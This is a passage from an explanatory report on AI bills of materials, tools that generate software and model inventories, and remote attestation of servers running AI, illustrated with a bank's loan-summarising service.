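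The GPU driver has a version and a producer, but its hash is recorded as "unknown" because in this example the cloud provider manages the driver, and the bank can read its version number but can't get the file. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving the line out, because the engineers then know they will need a reference value from somebody else before they can check a measurement of the driver. A complete AIBOM would also cover the tokenizer, the licences and the other Python packages.

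### CycloneDX and SPDX

Software can't reliably read an entry in a format that only one bank uses. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its current version, 1.7, is also Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. ISO (2026) has put SPDX 3.0 forward as a draft international standard. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January, and its features may still change. As of September, SPDX had not announced a final release.

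| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of the type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" |
| Dataset | A description inside the model's entry, or a separate data component | A "DatasetPackage" |
| Link from model to training data | A list of datasets in the model's entry | A "trainedOn" relationship |
| Dependency | A list showing what each component depends on | A "dependsOn" relationship |
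| Base model | An ancestor in the model's "pedigree" | A "descendantOf" relationship |

CycloneDX records much of the information about a model in the model's component entry. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) uses the open-weight model Qwen-7B as an example. It lists the model as the parent component and its configuration, code and weights files as children, each with an identifier. The BOM's author can then declare the list of files "complete". The same entry contains a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and test results.

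Some of the guide's examples would be poor templates for a security team. One lists the original Llama 3.2 model from Meta in the pedigree of a fine-tuned version, but the original's identifier has no version or commit, so a reader couldn't tell which copy was fine-tuned. The Qwen-7B example also labels the weights files as datasets, so a search for training data could return the weights.

SPDX records models, datasets, packages and people as separate elements connected by named relationships. A bank can use these relationships to find which of its models were trained on a certain dataset, but the author of the bill of materials has to choose the right ones. For example, "hasDataFile" can link a program to an AI model file, but the SPDX specification states that it does not imply a dependency. If the bank's tool follows only "dependsOn" relationships, it could miss the weights when searching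 the inference server's dependencies.

An SPDX entry can also be valid without a hash. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the required fields for a model's entry as supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. SPDX's *AI* profile adds two statements about the licence. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, an entry for a sentiment classifier, includes an accuracy score and the energy used to produce an answer, but no hash. SPDX has long had a place for hashes, so the bank can add them, but it should ask its suppliers for them explicitly.

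CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. For the bank's entry, whether the supplier fills in the hashes and commits matters more than which of the two formats it uses.

### What the formats leave out

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory describe three pilots. They started out hopeful about AIBOMs but came to want something more. In the first pilot, they designed an AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical risks. Many of its entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling it in by hand took too much work to scale.

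In the second pilot, the team tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team concluded that the scope of an AIBOM should depend on what someone can verify, and that a list of components does not show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

The third pilot produced AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), a set of 41 fields that software fills in mainly by scanning and testing the model. In a demonstration on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner blocked an unsafe pickle file and rejected a weights file in which the team had altered a single byte. Its test for whether a model had seen certain data in training was much weaker, scoring 0.65 on a small sample, where 0.5 is chance. The team recommends using such tests only to decide what to examine further.

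The team then compared 26 of the AIRS fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. It describes the overlap as strong for SPDX in identity and evaluation, and minimal for CycloneDX. The detailed comparison shows a smaller difference, with nine matches for SPDX and seven for CycloneDX. Fourteen fields matched neither format. They include:

- signatures on the model's files
- rules for which file types a program may load
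- adapters and where they attach to the model
- quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits to save memory
- results of tests for hidden behaviour

Some of the individual judgements look too harsh. According to the comparison, SPDX has no place for a list of file hashes, and CycloneDX has none for a base model or performance metrics. But SPDX lets authors attach a hash to each file. CycloneDX had its pedigree record before version 1.6, and Zhang and colleagues date its model card to June 2023.

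CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* also fills part of the gap, with standard names for quantization, the tokenizer and tuning methods such as LoRA. These names record that somebody used an adapter but don't identify the adapter file, so the bank still needs to list the adapter as a separate component with its own hash. The taxonomy also defines a property called "tune_method" but uses "tuning_method" in its example, so a tool that looks for one spelling would miss entries that use the other.

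### Parts that are hard to list

Nathanson and colleagues limited AIRS to the model and left out tools, retrieval databases and agents. Those parts often change faster than the model, and some are not files that the bank holds.

**Prompts.** The bank's engineers write instructions, such as "list all past defaults", that go to the model with every loan file. Changing one sentence could make the summariser leave defaults out. The G7 list has no element for prompts, but CycloneDX lets an author mark a component as a prompt template, and the bank can hash that template like any other file. This works well if engineers keep prompts with the rest of the code, but not if staff can edit them on a settings page without a new release.

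A model download can also contain a chat template, which puts the user's text into the format the model requires. Nathanson and colleagues list hidden prompts in a model file's settings as a threat. The template is often in a separate file, so a bank that hashes only the weights wouldn't notice if an attacker added an instruction to the template.

**Retrieval databases.** The bank might let the summariser look up passages from its lending policies and add them to the model's input. The G7 group gives databases as an example of a system component, so the AIBOM can name the database and its software. The contents are harder to record, because a hash of the whole database no longer matches once somebody adds a document. The bank could hash each approved document separately, or approve the collection in numbered snapshots. It should also record who can add documents, because those people can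 influence the summaries.

An agent is a program in which a model chooses what to do next and acts through tools, such as a search of credit records. The bank can list the tools it installed and what each one may do, but some agents also load tools from outside servers while they run, and these may change from task to task. The G7 list gives communication between agents as an example of data flow but has no element for an agent's permissions. Work on the formats is at an early stage. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) places agent security on the roadmap for the next release candidate. SPDX 3.0 has an optional field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out.

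**Outside model services.** If the bank replaced its own model with one that another company runs, it would send loan files over the network and receive summaries back. The bank would not have the weights, so it would have to mark their hash as unknown. The provider could also update the model without changing its public name. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that an SBOM for each change might overwhelm the provider and the customer. It suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically.

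CycloneDX and SPDX can both describe such services, or will soon. Ecma International lists a bill of materials for online services among CycloneDX's uses, and Bennet describes a new service profile in SPDX 3.1. The bank can record the provider, the model's stated version, the data it sends and the date of its last tests. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the record will not show it.

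## How are these inventories made, and how complete are they?

The bank could write the shortened entry for its loan summariser by hand, but a full inventory would cover hundreds of Python packages and change with every update, so organisations use software to generate most of it. The result depends on what that software reads and when. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* (April 2023) describes six types. One lists planned components, and the other five come from the source files, the build, the finished product, the installed system and the running program. SPDX's *SbomType* provides standard labels for these, so an author can record which type an SBOM is.

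### What each method finds

Suppose an engineer adds a small model to the loan summariser to sort scanned pages into payslips, tax forms and letters. The change needs a new Python package, here called page-tools, and a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when the service starts.

| Method | The Python package | The downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source and lock files | Finds it if a file declares it | Finds a name in the code at most |
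| Recording the build | Finds the version that the build installed | Misses it, because the download happens later |
| Scanning the finished container | Finds it if its installation records are intact | Misses it, because the download happens later |
| Observing the live process | Finds it once the program loads it | Can find the file and hash it |

**Source and lock files.** A Python project often declares its packages in a requirements file. That file may allow any version of page-tools from 2.0 onwards, and it usually omits the packages that page-tools itself needs. A lock file is more precise. A package manager, the program that installs packages, works out a full set of compatible versions, including the dependencies of dependencies, and writes each one into the lock file. An inventory tool can copy this list, but the resulting inventory will miss anything an engineer installed by hand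 and may include packages that never run in the finished product.

A tool that runs during the build can record what was actually installed, and the same process can sign both the inventory and the product. CISA notes that this may require changes to the build process, and that the system may later load a different version of a component. When the bank trains a model itself, the training run is the equivalent of the build. A tool can record the dataset, settings and output files during the run, and some tools also sign that record.

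A scanner can make an inventory from a finished container, which is a packaged copy of a program with the files it needs. Python leaves a small folder of records for each package it installs, and the scanner can read these without the source code. The bank can therefore scan a supplier's software and compare the result with the supplier's own SBOM. The scanner may miss a package if a developer copied its code into the product without those records.

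A tool that monitors the **live process** can list the packages a program loads and the outside addresses it contacts, so this is the only one of the four methods that can catch the download. The tool has to be running when the program starts, because the program may read the weights into memory and close the file soon afterwards. It also has to run for long enough. If the summariser loads a package only when a customer sends a spreadsheet, a week without spreadsheets will leave that package off the list.

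The bank could make its inventory easier to produce by copying the sorting model into the container during the build. The build and container methods could then both find the file, and the service would no longer depend on what Hugging Face returned that day.

### How accurate are SBOM tools on Python projects?

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools against a hand-checked list of 660 packages. The researchers compiled the list from 100 Python projects on GitHub, using the projects' declarations and their import statements, which name the packages a program uses. They then gave each tool each project's folder. In the results below, recall is the share of packages on the list that a tool found, and precision is the share of packages a tool reported that were on the list.

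| Tool | Projects with a usable SBOM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom (GitHub) | 36 | 73.8% | 58.5% |
| cdxgen (CycloneDX) | 98 | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| sbom-tool (Microsoft) | 100 | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.0% | 16.9% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| ScanCode | 100 | Found no packages | Found no packages |

GitHub's tool did best but still missed about four packages in ten, and its figures cover only 36 projects, which may have been easier than the rest. The precision figures are probably too low, because they count as errors real but indirect dependencies that the researchers had not included. Low recall is harder to excuse, because a person could find most of the missed packages by reading the project.

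Some of the causes are mundane. Developers sometimes list packages in a file called install.txt, while tools search for requirements.txt. The package opencv-python appears in code under a different name, "cv2". Of the 660 packages, 74% had no stated version, so a tool could only leave the version blank or guess.

The accuracy test used tool versions from October 2024. A year later, Wang and colleagues used new versions to repeat a separate test, which measured how closely the package lists from pairs of tools matched across a much larger set of projects. Average agreement for Python fell from 10.1% to 8.4%. On average, a tool's 2025 results for Python matched its own 2024 results by only 47%. A bank that updates its SBOM tool could therefore see much of its inventory change even though its software has not.

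In one project, two tools also gave different SHA-1 hashes for a file called COPYING. The likely cause was unclear naming, because ORT had listed three hashes under that name and one of them matched the other tool's list. Anyone using an SBOM's hashes as reference values would need each file's full path too.

### Lock files help, when they exist

In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran Syft and Trivy on lock files instead of whole projects. Both tools listed all 1,997 dependencies from 65 Python lock files with the correct names and versions. In the other study, Syft found only 12% of packages.

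The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues used the lock file itself as the correct answer, so their test shows that the tools can copy a lock file without mistakes, but not whether the lock file matches the software. Wang and colleagues also read the code, so they counted packages that developers had never declared.

Few Python projects have a lock file to copy. Zhou and colleagues found one in 23 of 243 projects, and their script could create one for only 42 of the other 220. They attribute most of the failures to using the same package manager for every project, whereas a bank's engineers could choose a suitable one for each. But a lock file made afterwards records the versions a package manager would choose today, not the ones that earlier builds installed.

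Scanning an accurate list of packages for known flaws also produces many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues scanned SBOMs made from lock files, then checked the results for 16 projects by hand. They could confirm nine of the 113 reported flaws, so 92% were false alarms. Usually the project included the faulty package but never used the faulty part of it. The sample is small, but a bank with hundreds of systems should expect to spend much of its review time on flaws that don't affect it.

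The researchers recommend checking which functions a program actually calls and dropping reports about the rest. This is sensible for accidental flaws, but it is dangerous for malicious packages because their code can run without the program calling it. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8, for example, ran whenever Python started, so such a filter could have dropped reports about it as unused code.

Scanning a project's code can find packages that its declarations omit. *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025) describes a rule-based program that looks for imported packages in AI projects. The program reached 82% precision and 96% recall when checked against lists that two researchers made independently. Generative AI tools scored 28% and 34% on the same task, but that comparison is a year old and newer models may do much better.

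### Models that appear only in code

Package tools can read dependency declarations, but most projects have no equivalent file for models. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for a core function. In 58.9% of them, the models' names appeared only in the source code. Only 12% of the projects specified which version of a model to load, so the others might download different weights if the model's developer had updated the files. Projects with several models did worse, with only 13.5% listing every model somewhere outside the code.

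*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Developers tended to add models without removing old ones, and they documented these changes less often than changes to ordinary packages. Some added a model only to test another one. An inventory taken from source code could therefore list five models for a service that uses one, and someone would have to observe the running process to tell which.

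Both studies cover open-source projects. A bank with a strict release process may keep better records, but its suppliers may build on projects like these.

### The Hugging Face study

A tool can try to build an inventory of the model itself from whatever the developer has published. The OWASP AIBOM Generator does this for models on Hugging Face. Its makers presented it at the RSAC security conference in 2025 and later gave it to OWASP, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). A user enters a model's address, and the generator reads the model card, settings and other details on the model's page, arranges them in a CycloneDX file, and scores the result for completeness out of 100. An earlier tool works in a similar way. When D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues tried it on 312 models, they ran into incomplete metadata and inconsistent model cards (*ALOHA*, 2025).

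Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the OWASP generator on a far larger scale in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3%. Most of these models, like the bank's, generate text. The mean score was 54.31, and every model scored between 46.6 and 68.7.

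The generator calculates the score from five categories of fields:

```
category points = (fields present / fields in category) x weight
final score     = sum of category points x penalty factor
```

Using the average coverage of each category gives the following:

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
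| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| **Total before penalties** | **100** | | **57.00** |

The generator reduces the score by 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, by 10% if two or three "critical" fields are missing, and by 20% if four or more "critical" fields are missing. A 5% penalty would reduce 57.0 to 54.2, very close to the reported mean, so the typical model probably lost only 5%.

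The perfect result for required fields is easy to achieve, because the generator can fill in all four without knowing anything about the model. These fields give the file's format (CycloneDX), the version of that format, and the file's own serial number and version. Even a model with an empty page would probably earn these 20 points. Without them, the average model has 37 of a possible 80 points, or 46%.

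The metadata category also barely distinguishes one model from another, because almost every file has the same two of its five fields, the model's purpose and supplier, and almost none has the other three. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call an "illusion of completeness", in ordinary SBOMs. All six tools filled in every field that the formats require but left many of the more useful ones empty.

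The counts for individual fields are more useful to a bank than the overall score:

| Information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Substantive description | 211 | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

Nearly every file had something in its description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. No file listed an intended use, probably because the generator failed to pick that text up. Hugging Face's template for model cards has a heading for intended uses, and many developers write something under it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their figures are therefore good evidence of what the bank would get from this generator,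 but weaker evidence of what developers have written.

Poor documentation is still part of the explanation. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face leave more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method empty. The reuse method is how someone made a model from another, such as by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it, and without this entry the bank may be unable to trace the model's lineage. The other study's figure for licences may be higher because it only covered models with more than 100 downloads.

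### Completeness is not accuracy

OWASP describes its score as a measure of how well a model is documented. It doesn't measure whether the documentation is true. A developer gets the same credit for naming the wrong licence as for naming the right one, and gets credit for declaring datasets even if they list only one of the twenty used in training. The generator can't check these claims against the weights.

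The score is also a poor way to choose between copies of a model. Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed versions of well-known models, such as Llama and Gemma, re-uploaded by third parties. These copies may be good, but a high score does not show that the weights came from the original developer.

The fields that Erfan and colleagues report on do not include a hash of the model's files, so the bank would have to calculate its own reference values even with a top-scoring AIBOM.

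### AIGen and training records

A bank that trains or fine-tunes its own models has better sources than a public web page. Many teams use MLflow, an open-source platform that records each training run's settings, results and output files. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, present a tool that turns such records into an AIBOM in SPDX 3.0 format. (AIBoMGen, a separate tool with a confusingly similar name, signs an inventory during training.)

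AIGen uses a small module for each source. The MLflow module copies model versions, training settings and test results directly. The Kaggle module, named after a dataset-sharing site, reads a dataset's column headings and description to work out what kind of data it holds. The GitHub module sends training scripts and documentation to a language model, which writes prose fields such as a summary of the training method. Users can rank the modules for each field, and if the preferred one finds nothing, AIGen tries the next. The language model can run on the organisation's own machines, so the bank would not have to send its code to another company.

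Pepe and colleagues added MLflow to the training scripts of eight open-source projects, then tried AIGen on them. For the written fields, they used a small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They rated 59% of the 124 fields AIGen produced as perfect and another 32% as good, meaning that only minor details were missing. The remaining 11 or so had serious gaps or factual errors.

The fields taken directly from MLflow and Kaggle were consistently perfect. The errors were in the prose written by the language model, which sometimes invented facts or lost track of a long file. The "limitations" field was a particular problem because the scripts and documentation often did not contain the answer. A larger model might summarise the code better, but it would not supply the missing information about limitations.

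An invented limitation is worse than an empty field, because a reader has no reason to question it. The bank could let AIGen fill in the fields it copies automatically and have the engineer who trained the model approve the ones it writes. The bank should also test the tool on its own projects first, because the researchers used only eight projects and had set up MLflow specially in all of them. A real team may have skipped MLflow for some runs.

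### Finding AI that nobody registered

All these methods start from a system that somebody already knows about. They won't help if a loan officer at a bank pastes customers' files into a public chatbot, or if the marketing team pays for an AI writing service on a company card. Security staff often call this shadow AI. The bank's model inventory will omit it unless somebody looks for it.

Engineers can find models in the bank's own software by searching the code. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found their open-source projects by searching for code that both imports a library that can load models and calls the function that loads one. A bank could run the same search on its own repositories, and also search for the addresses and access keys of outside model services. This should find more models than a review of documentation would, because many projects name their models only in the code. It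 can still miss a model whose name comes from a settings page.

Other AI leaves traces outside the code. Network logs can show which staff computers contact known AI services, and how often. Invoices and expense claims can reveal subscriptions, and cloud bills can reveal rented GPUs that no registered project uses. None of these records will show a chatbot on an employee's own phone. They may also miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to a product the bank already uses, because the network address and the bill stay the same. The bank has to ask suppliers about such features, and ideally its contracts should require suppliers to give notice of them.

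The bank can also survey its staff, but the answers will probably understate how much AI they use. Some people won't admit to using a tool that their employer forbids, and others won't realise that the transcription button in their meeting software uses AI. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they can register a tool quickly and won't be punished for having already used it. The bank also needs to find out what data people have put into each tool it finds, which a network log usually can't show.

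## How does a computer prove what software it started?

The bank's inventory lists the files the bank approved for the loan summariser, and remote attestation lets the bank check whether the rented server started those files. The evidence begins with a record the server makes while starting up.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware on the mainboard runs first and loads a small program called a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, the server's attestation chip. The bootloader has to record the kernel's hash before the kernel runs because an altered kernel could report a false one.

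The TPM keeps the record in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement, and the TPM then calculates:

```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

H is a hash function, and || means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The final value therefore depends on every measurement since the server last restarted.

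In a toy version of this process with two-digit numbers, "hashing" two numbers means writing them side by side as a four-digit number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The register starts at 00.

| Stage | Measurement | Joined number | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Kernel | 27 | 4127 | 53 |
| Inference server | 68 | 5368 | 33 |

The bank expects the register to end at 33. If an intruder replaces the kernel with one whose measurement is 28, the register goes from 41 to 54 and ends at 36. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the server loads the same three programs but measures the inference server before the kernel, the register goes from 41 to 94 and ends at 18.

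The altered kernel controls the server once it is running, and its author may know that the bank expects 33. But the register already contains 54, and the kernel can only extend it, so the kernel would need a false measurement that turns 54 into 33. This is easy to find in the toy version, where trying every two-digit number shows that 65 works. With SHA-256, the attacker would need about 2^256 guesses, far more than any computer could make. Restarting the server clears the register, but it also reruns the original firmware, which starts a new record.

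### The event log

A single expected value works well for the earliest stages, which run once in a fixed order. After that, an operating system may start hundreds of programs in an order that varies, so a healthy server could produce many different final values.

The server therefore also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. Whoever checks the server puts the logged measurements through the formula again and compares the result with the register, as *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes for routers and similar equipment. An intruder can edit the log, which has no signature of its own, but the recalculated value will then no longer match the register.

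A TPM has between 8 and 24 registers, and by convention different registers cover firmware, the bootloader and the operating system. This lets the bank update its kernel without changing the expected value for the firmware. Linux can also measure programs as it launches them, but the bank has to turn this feature on. Without it, the record would stop at the kernel and omit the inference server in the toy example.

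### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defines a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The vocabulary includes roles that any company or machine can take on. Suppose the bank encrypts its loan files and keeps the key in a separate key service, which should give the key only to a server running approved software.

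| Role | What it does | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The rented server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A program in the bank's own data centre |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The maker of the TPM or server |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The hardware maker for firmware, the bank's engineers for the rest |

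Two further roles involve setting the rules. One owner decides what evidence the verifier accepts, and another decides what the relying party does with each result. At the bank, the security team might do the first job and the head of credit operations the second.

The bank could also be on the other side of the arrangement. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to keep its machine-learning model secret from the customers who run it. The manufacturer ships the model encrypted and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation.

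### One exchange, step by step

The loan summariser's server has just started and asks the key service for the key to the loan files.

1. **Challenge.** The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, that it will use only once. The key service passes it to the server with a list of the registers to report.
2. **Quote.** The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into one message and signs it with its attestation key, a private key that never leaves the TPM. The server sends this signed message, called a quote, to the key service along with the event log and the TPM's certificates. The key service forwards everything to the verifier.
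3. **Certificates and signature.** The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key, which the bank stored in advance. It then checks the signature on the quote.
4. **Freshness.** The verifier checks that the quote contains the nonce it sent and that the reply didn't take too long.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier recalculates the registers from the log, then compares the log entries with the bank's reference values. It can skip the log for any register that already holds a known good value.
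6. **Decision.** The verifier signs a result and sends it to the key service. If the result meets the key service's own rules, the server gets the key.

Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks. An altered kernel would fail the comparison, so the server would start but could not read any loan files. Altered weights would fail only if a program that the bank trusts had also measured them.

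Here the key service asks the verifier about each request, which Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model. In their passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show that result to several relying parties. This would suit the bank if its loan database and an outside company also needed proof, because neither would need to understand TPM evidence or contact the verifier. However, results go out of date. A server that passes at nine o'clock could restart with different software at ten and still hold the old result, so the bank should make results expire quickly.

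### What the challenge prevents

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a genuine quote on Monday, replace the kernel on Wednesday and send the verifier Monday's quote, whose signature would still be valid. Because the verifier chooses a new, unpredictable number as the nonce each time, a saved quote can't contain the current one.

A signed timestamp could do the same job, but only if the hardware has a clock that the intruder cannot change. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no such clock.

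The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may be much older. A server that started in January can sign January's measurements in June, and the new signature does not show whether they still describe the server.

An intruder might also write a false quote containing the expected values and the current nonce, then ask the TPM to sign it. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group's specification for the chip, prevents this. Every message that the TPM creates about its own state begins with a reserved value, and the TPM will not use the attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that value.

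### What the bank still has to trust

Each stage measures the next, but no earlier stage measures the firmware code that takes the first measurement. If an attacker controls this code, they can make it report the approved hash for an altered bootloader, and then the later measurements can't be trusted either. This code is therefore a root of trust, like the TPM itself. The TPM's maker can't vouch for it because it is outside the TPM. The server's maker has to protect it, for example by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

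The bank also trusts the TPM to keep its keys secret and the manufacturer to issue certificates only for genuine chips. The bank needs to know which computer the chip is in, so TCG provides for a second certificate, in which the computer's maker vouches for the connection between the two. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a thief who moves a TPM into a counterfeit device may still be able to make that device look authentic. They recommend physical protection, which is the cloud provider's responsibility when the server is rented.

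Finally, the bank has to trust its reference values, because malicious code added before anyone calculates them will pass the comparison.

### How confidential virtual machines change this

On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor can read and change the memory after measured boot has finished. The virtual machine's TPM is usually also software that the provider runs. The bank's record of its own software would then depend on the provider's honesty.

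In a confidential virtual machine, the processor takes the first measurement and protects the memory from the hypervisor. The hypervisor still creates the virtual machine and loads its first software, so it could load an altered version. In *PAL\*M*, a system for attesting to facts about AI models, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker controls the hypervisor, and conclude that a new virtual machine should not be trusted until it has produced evidence. The hardware reports which software the hypervisor loaded, and the bank decides whether it is the right software.

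In AMD SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, measures the virtual machine one page of memory at a time. For each page, it hashes together the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. This is the TPM's formula with more inputs, so changing a byte or swapping the order in which two pages are loaded changes the final value.

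According to Asad and colleagues, this measurement typically covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings, a small set of start-up files and the initial state of the processor. The number of virtual processors also affects the result, so the bank needs a new reference value if it rents a larger machine, even if the software is identical.

The launch measurement does not cover files that the virtual machine reads later, such as the inference server, the Python packages and the weights, and SEV-SNP has no registers for adding them. Instead, the virtual machine can supply 64 bytes of its own data each time it requests a report, and the AMD Secure Processor signs them as part of the report. A start-up program could hash the weights and the packages, list the hashes, and put a hash of the list in those 64 bytes. The processor signs the bytes without checking them, so the bank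 can rely on the list only if the launch measurement covers the program that made it.

The bank can also run a virtual TPM inside the protected machine, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. This gives the bank registers it can extend, and an intruder who takes over the kernel still cannot reach the virtual TPM's keys.

The AMD Secure Processor signs each report with a key that is specific to the chip and its firmware version, and AMD's certificates authenticate the key. Some cloud providers don't want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD also offers them a signing key whose certificate leaves out the chip's identity.

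In **Intel TDX**, protected software on the processor called the TDX module measures the virtual machine as the hypervisor creates it. TDX also provides four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend later, in the same way as a TPM's. Often the launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, which then records the kernel in one of these registers.

Signing takes two steps. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report, and the processor adds a code that only the same physical machine can check. The hypervisor then carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small protected Intel program that runs on the server but outside the virtual machine. The enclave checks the code to make sure nobody changed the report on the way, then signs the report with a key backed by Intel's certificates, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe in *ENCLAVEX*, a paper on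 a platform for running AI in protected machines.

| | TPM in a physical server | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first measurement | The first firmware code | AMD Secure Processor | TDX module |
| Covers at the start | Firmware, bootloader and kernel | The virtual machine's initial memory and processor state | The virtual machine's initial contents |
| Can add later | Measurements, by extending registers | 64 bytes with each report | Measurements in four registers, and 64 bytes with each report |
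| Signs the evidence | The TPM | AMD Secure Processor | Intel's quoting enclave |

These designs cover the main processor and its memory. A GPU has to produce evidence of its own.

### Who is shut out, and who is not

SEV-SNP and TDX aim to keep out the hypervisor, the provider's management software, its administrators and other customers on the same server. With SEV-SNP, the bank still depends on the provider, which can switch the machine off at any time and whose staff have physical access to the hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that, under this threat model, customers trust the cloud company not to attack the chip physically but distrust it as the operator of the hypervisor. The distinction makes some sense because an attack through software could reach thousands of servers at once, while a physical attack needs somebody in the building with special equipment.

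The protection does not keep out people who have legitimate access. Many organisations run their AI services with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. If the provider manages Kubernetes for the bank, the provider's staff could regain access this way. ENCLAVEX releases keys only to a program that has passed attestation, and it disables the features that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. Removing remote sessions from the approved image is simpler. The launch measurement would then reveal any attempt to restore them in the parts it covers.

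Even if the measurement matches, the verifier also has to confirm that SEV-SNP's debug setting is off and that the processor's firmware is recent enough to include important security fixes. The debug setting opens the virtual machine to inspection, and the report lists it separately from the measurement.

SEV-SNP can also block the wrong software before it runs. The bank calculates the expected measurement, signs it and gives it to the provider to use at launch. If the AMD Secure Processor's own measurement differs, the launch fails. The provider could leave out the signed measurement and start an altered machine, but the report would then lack the fingerprint of the bank's signing key.

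### Tying the connection to the machine

An intruder could set up a fake loan summariser and redirect the bank's traffic to it. When the verifier sends a nonce, the fake server forwards it to a genuine, approved machine, which returns a valid report containing that nonce. The fake server passes the report to the verifier. Every check succeeds, and loan officers then send customers' files to the intruder.

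The nonce cannot prevent this because the report really is new. The bank needs to know that the machine in the report is also the machine at the other end of its connection. It can find out by using the keys behind TLS, the standard method for encrypting web traffic:

1. The confidential virtual machine generates a new pair of TLS keys and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It hashes the public key and puts the hash, together with the bank's nonce, in the 64 bytes that it can add to the report. A 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce fill the space exactly.
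3. The processor's signature then covers the key's hash as well as the measurement.
4. The bank checks that the server it has connected to is using the key in the report.

The fake server can still forward the genuine report, but the report now identifies the genuine machine's key. The fake server can't use that key because the private half never left the protected memory. If it uses its own key, the hashes don't match.

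With a TPM, the same protection can come from certificates. In the scheme that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the device has one key to identify itself when a connection opens and another to sign quotes. The manufacturer puts the same serial number in both keys' certificates. If a compromised router presents a healthy router's quote as its own, the serial numbers in the two certificates will differ.

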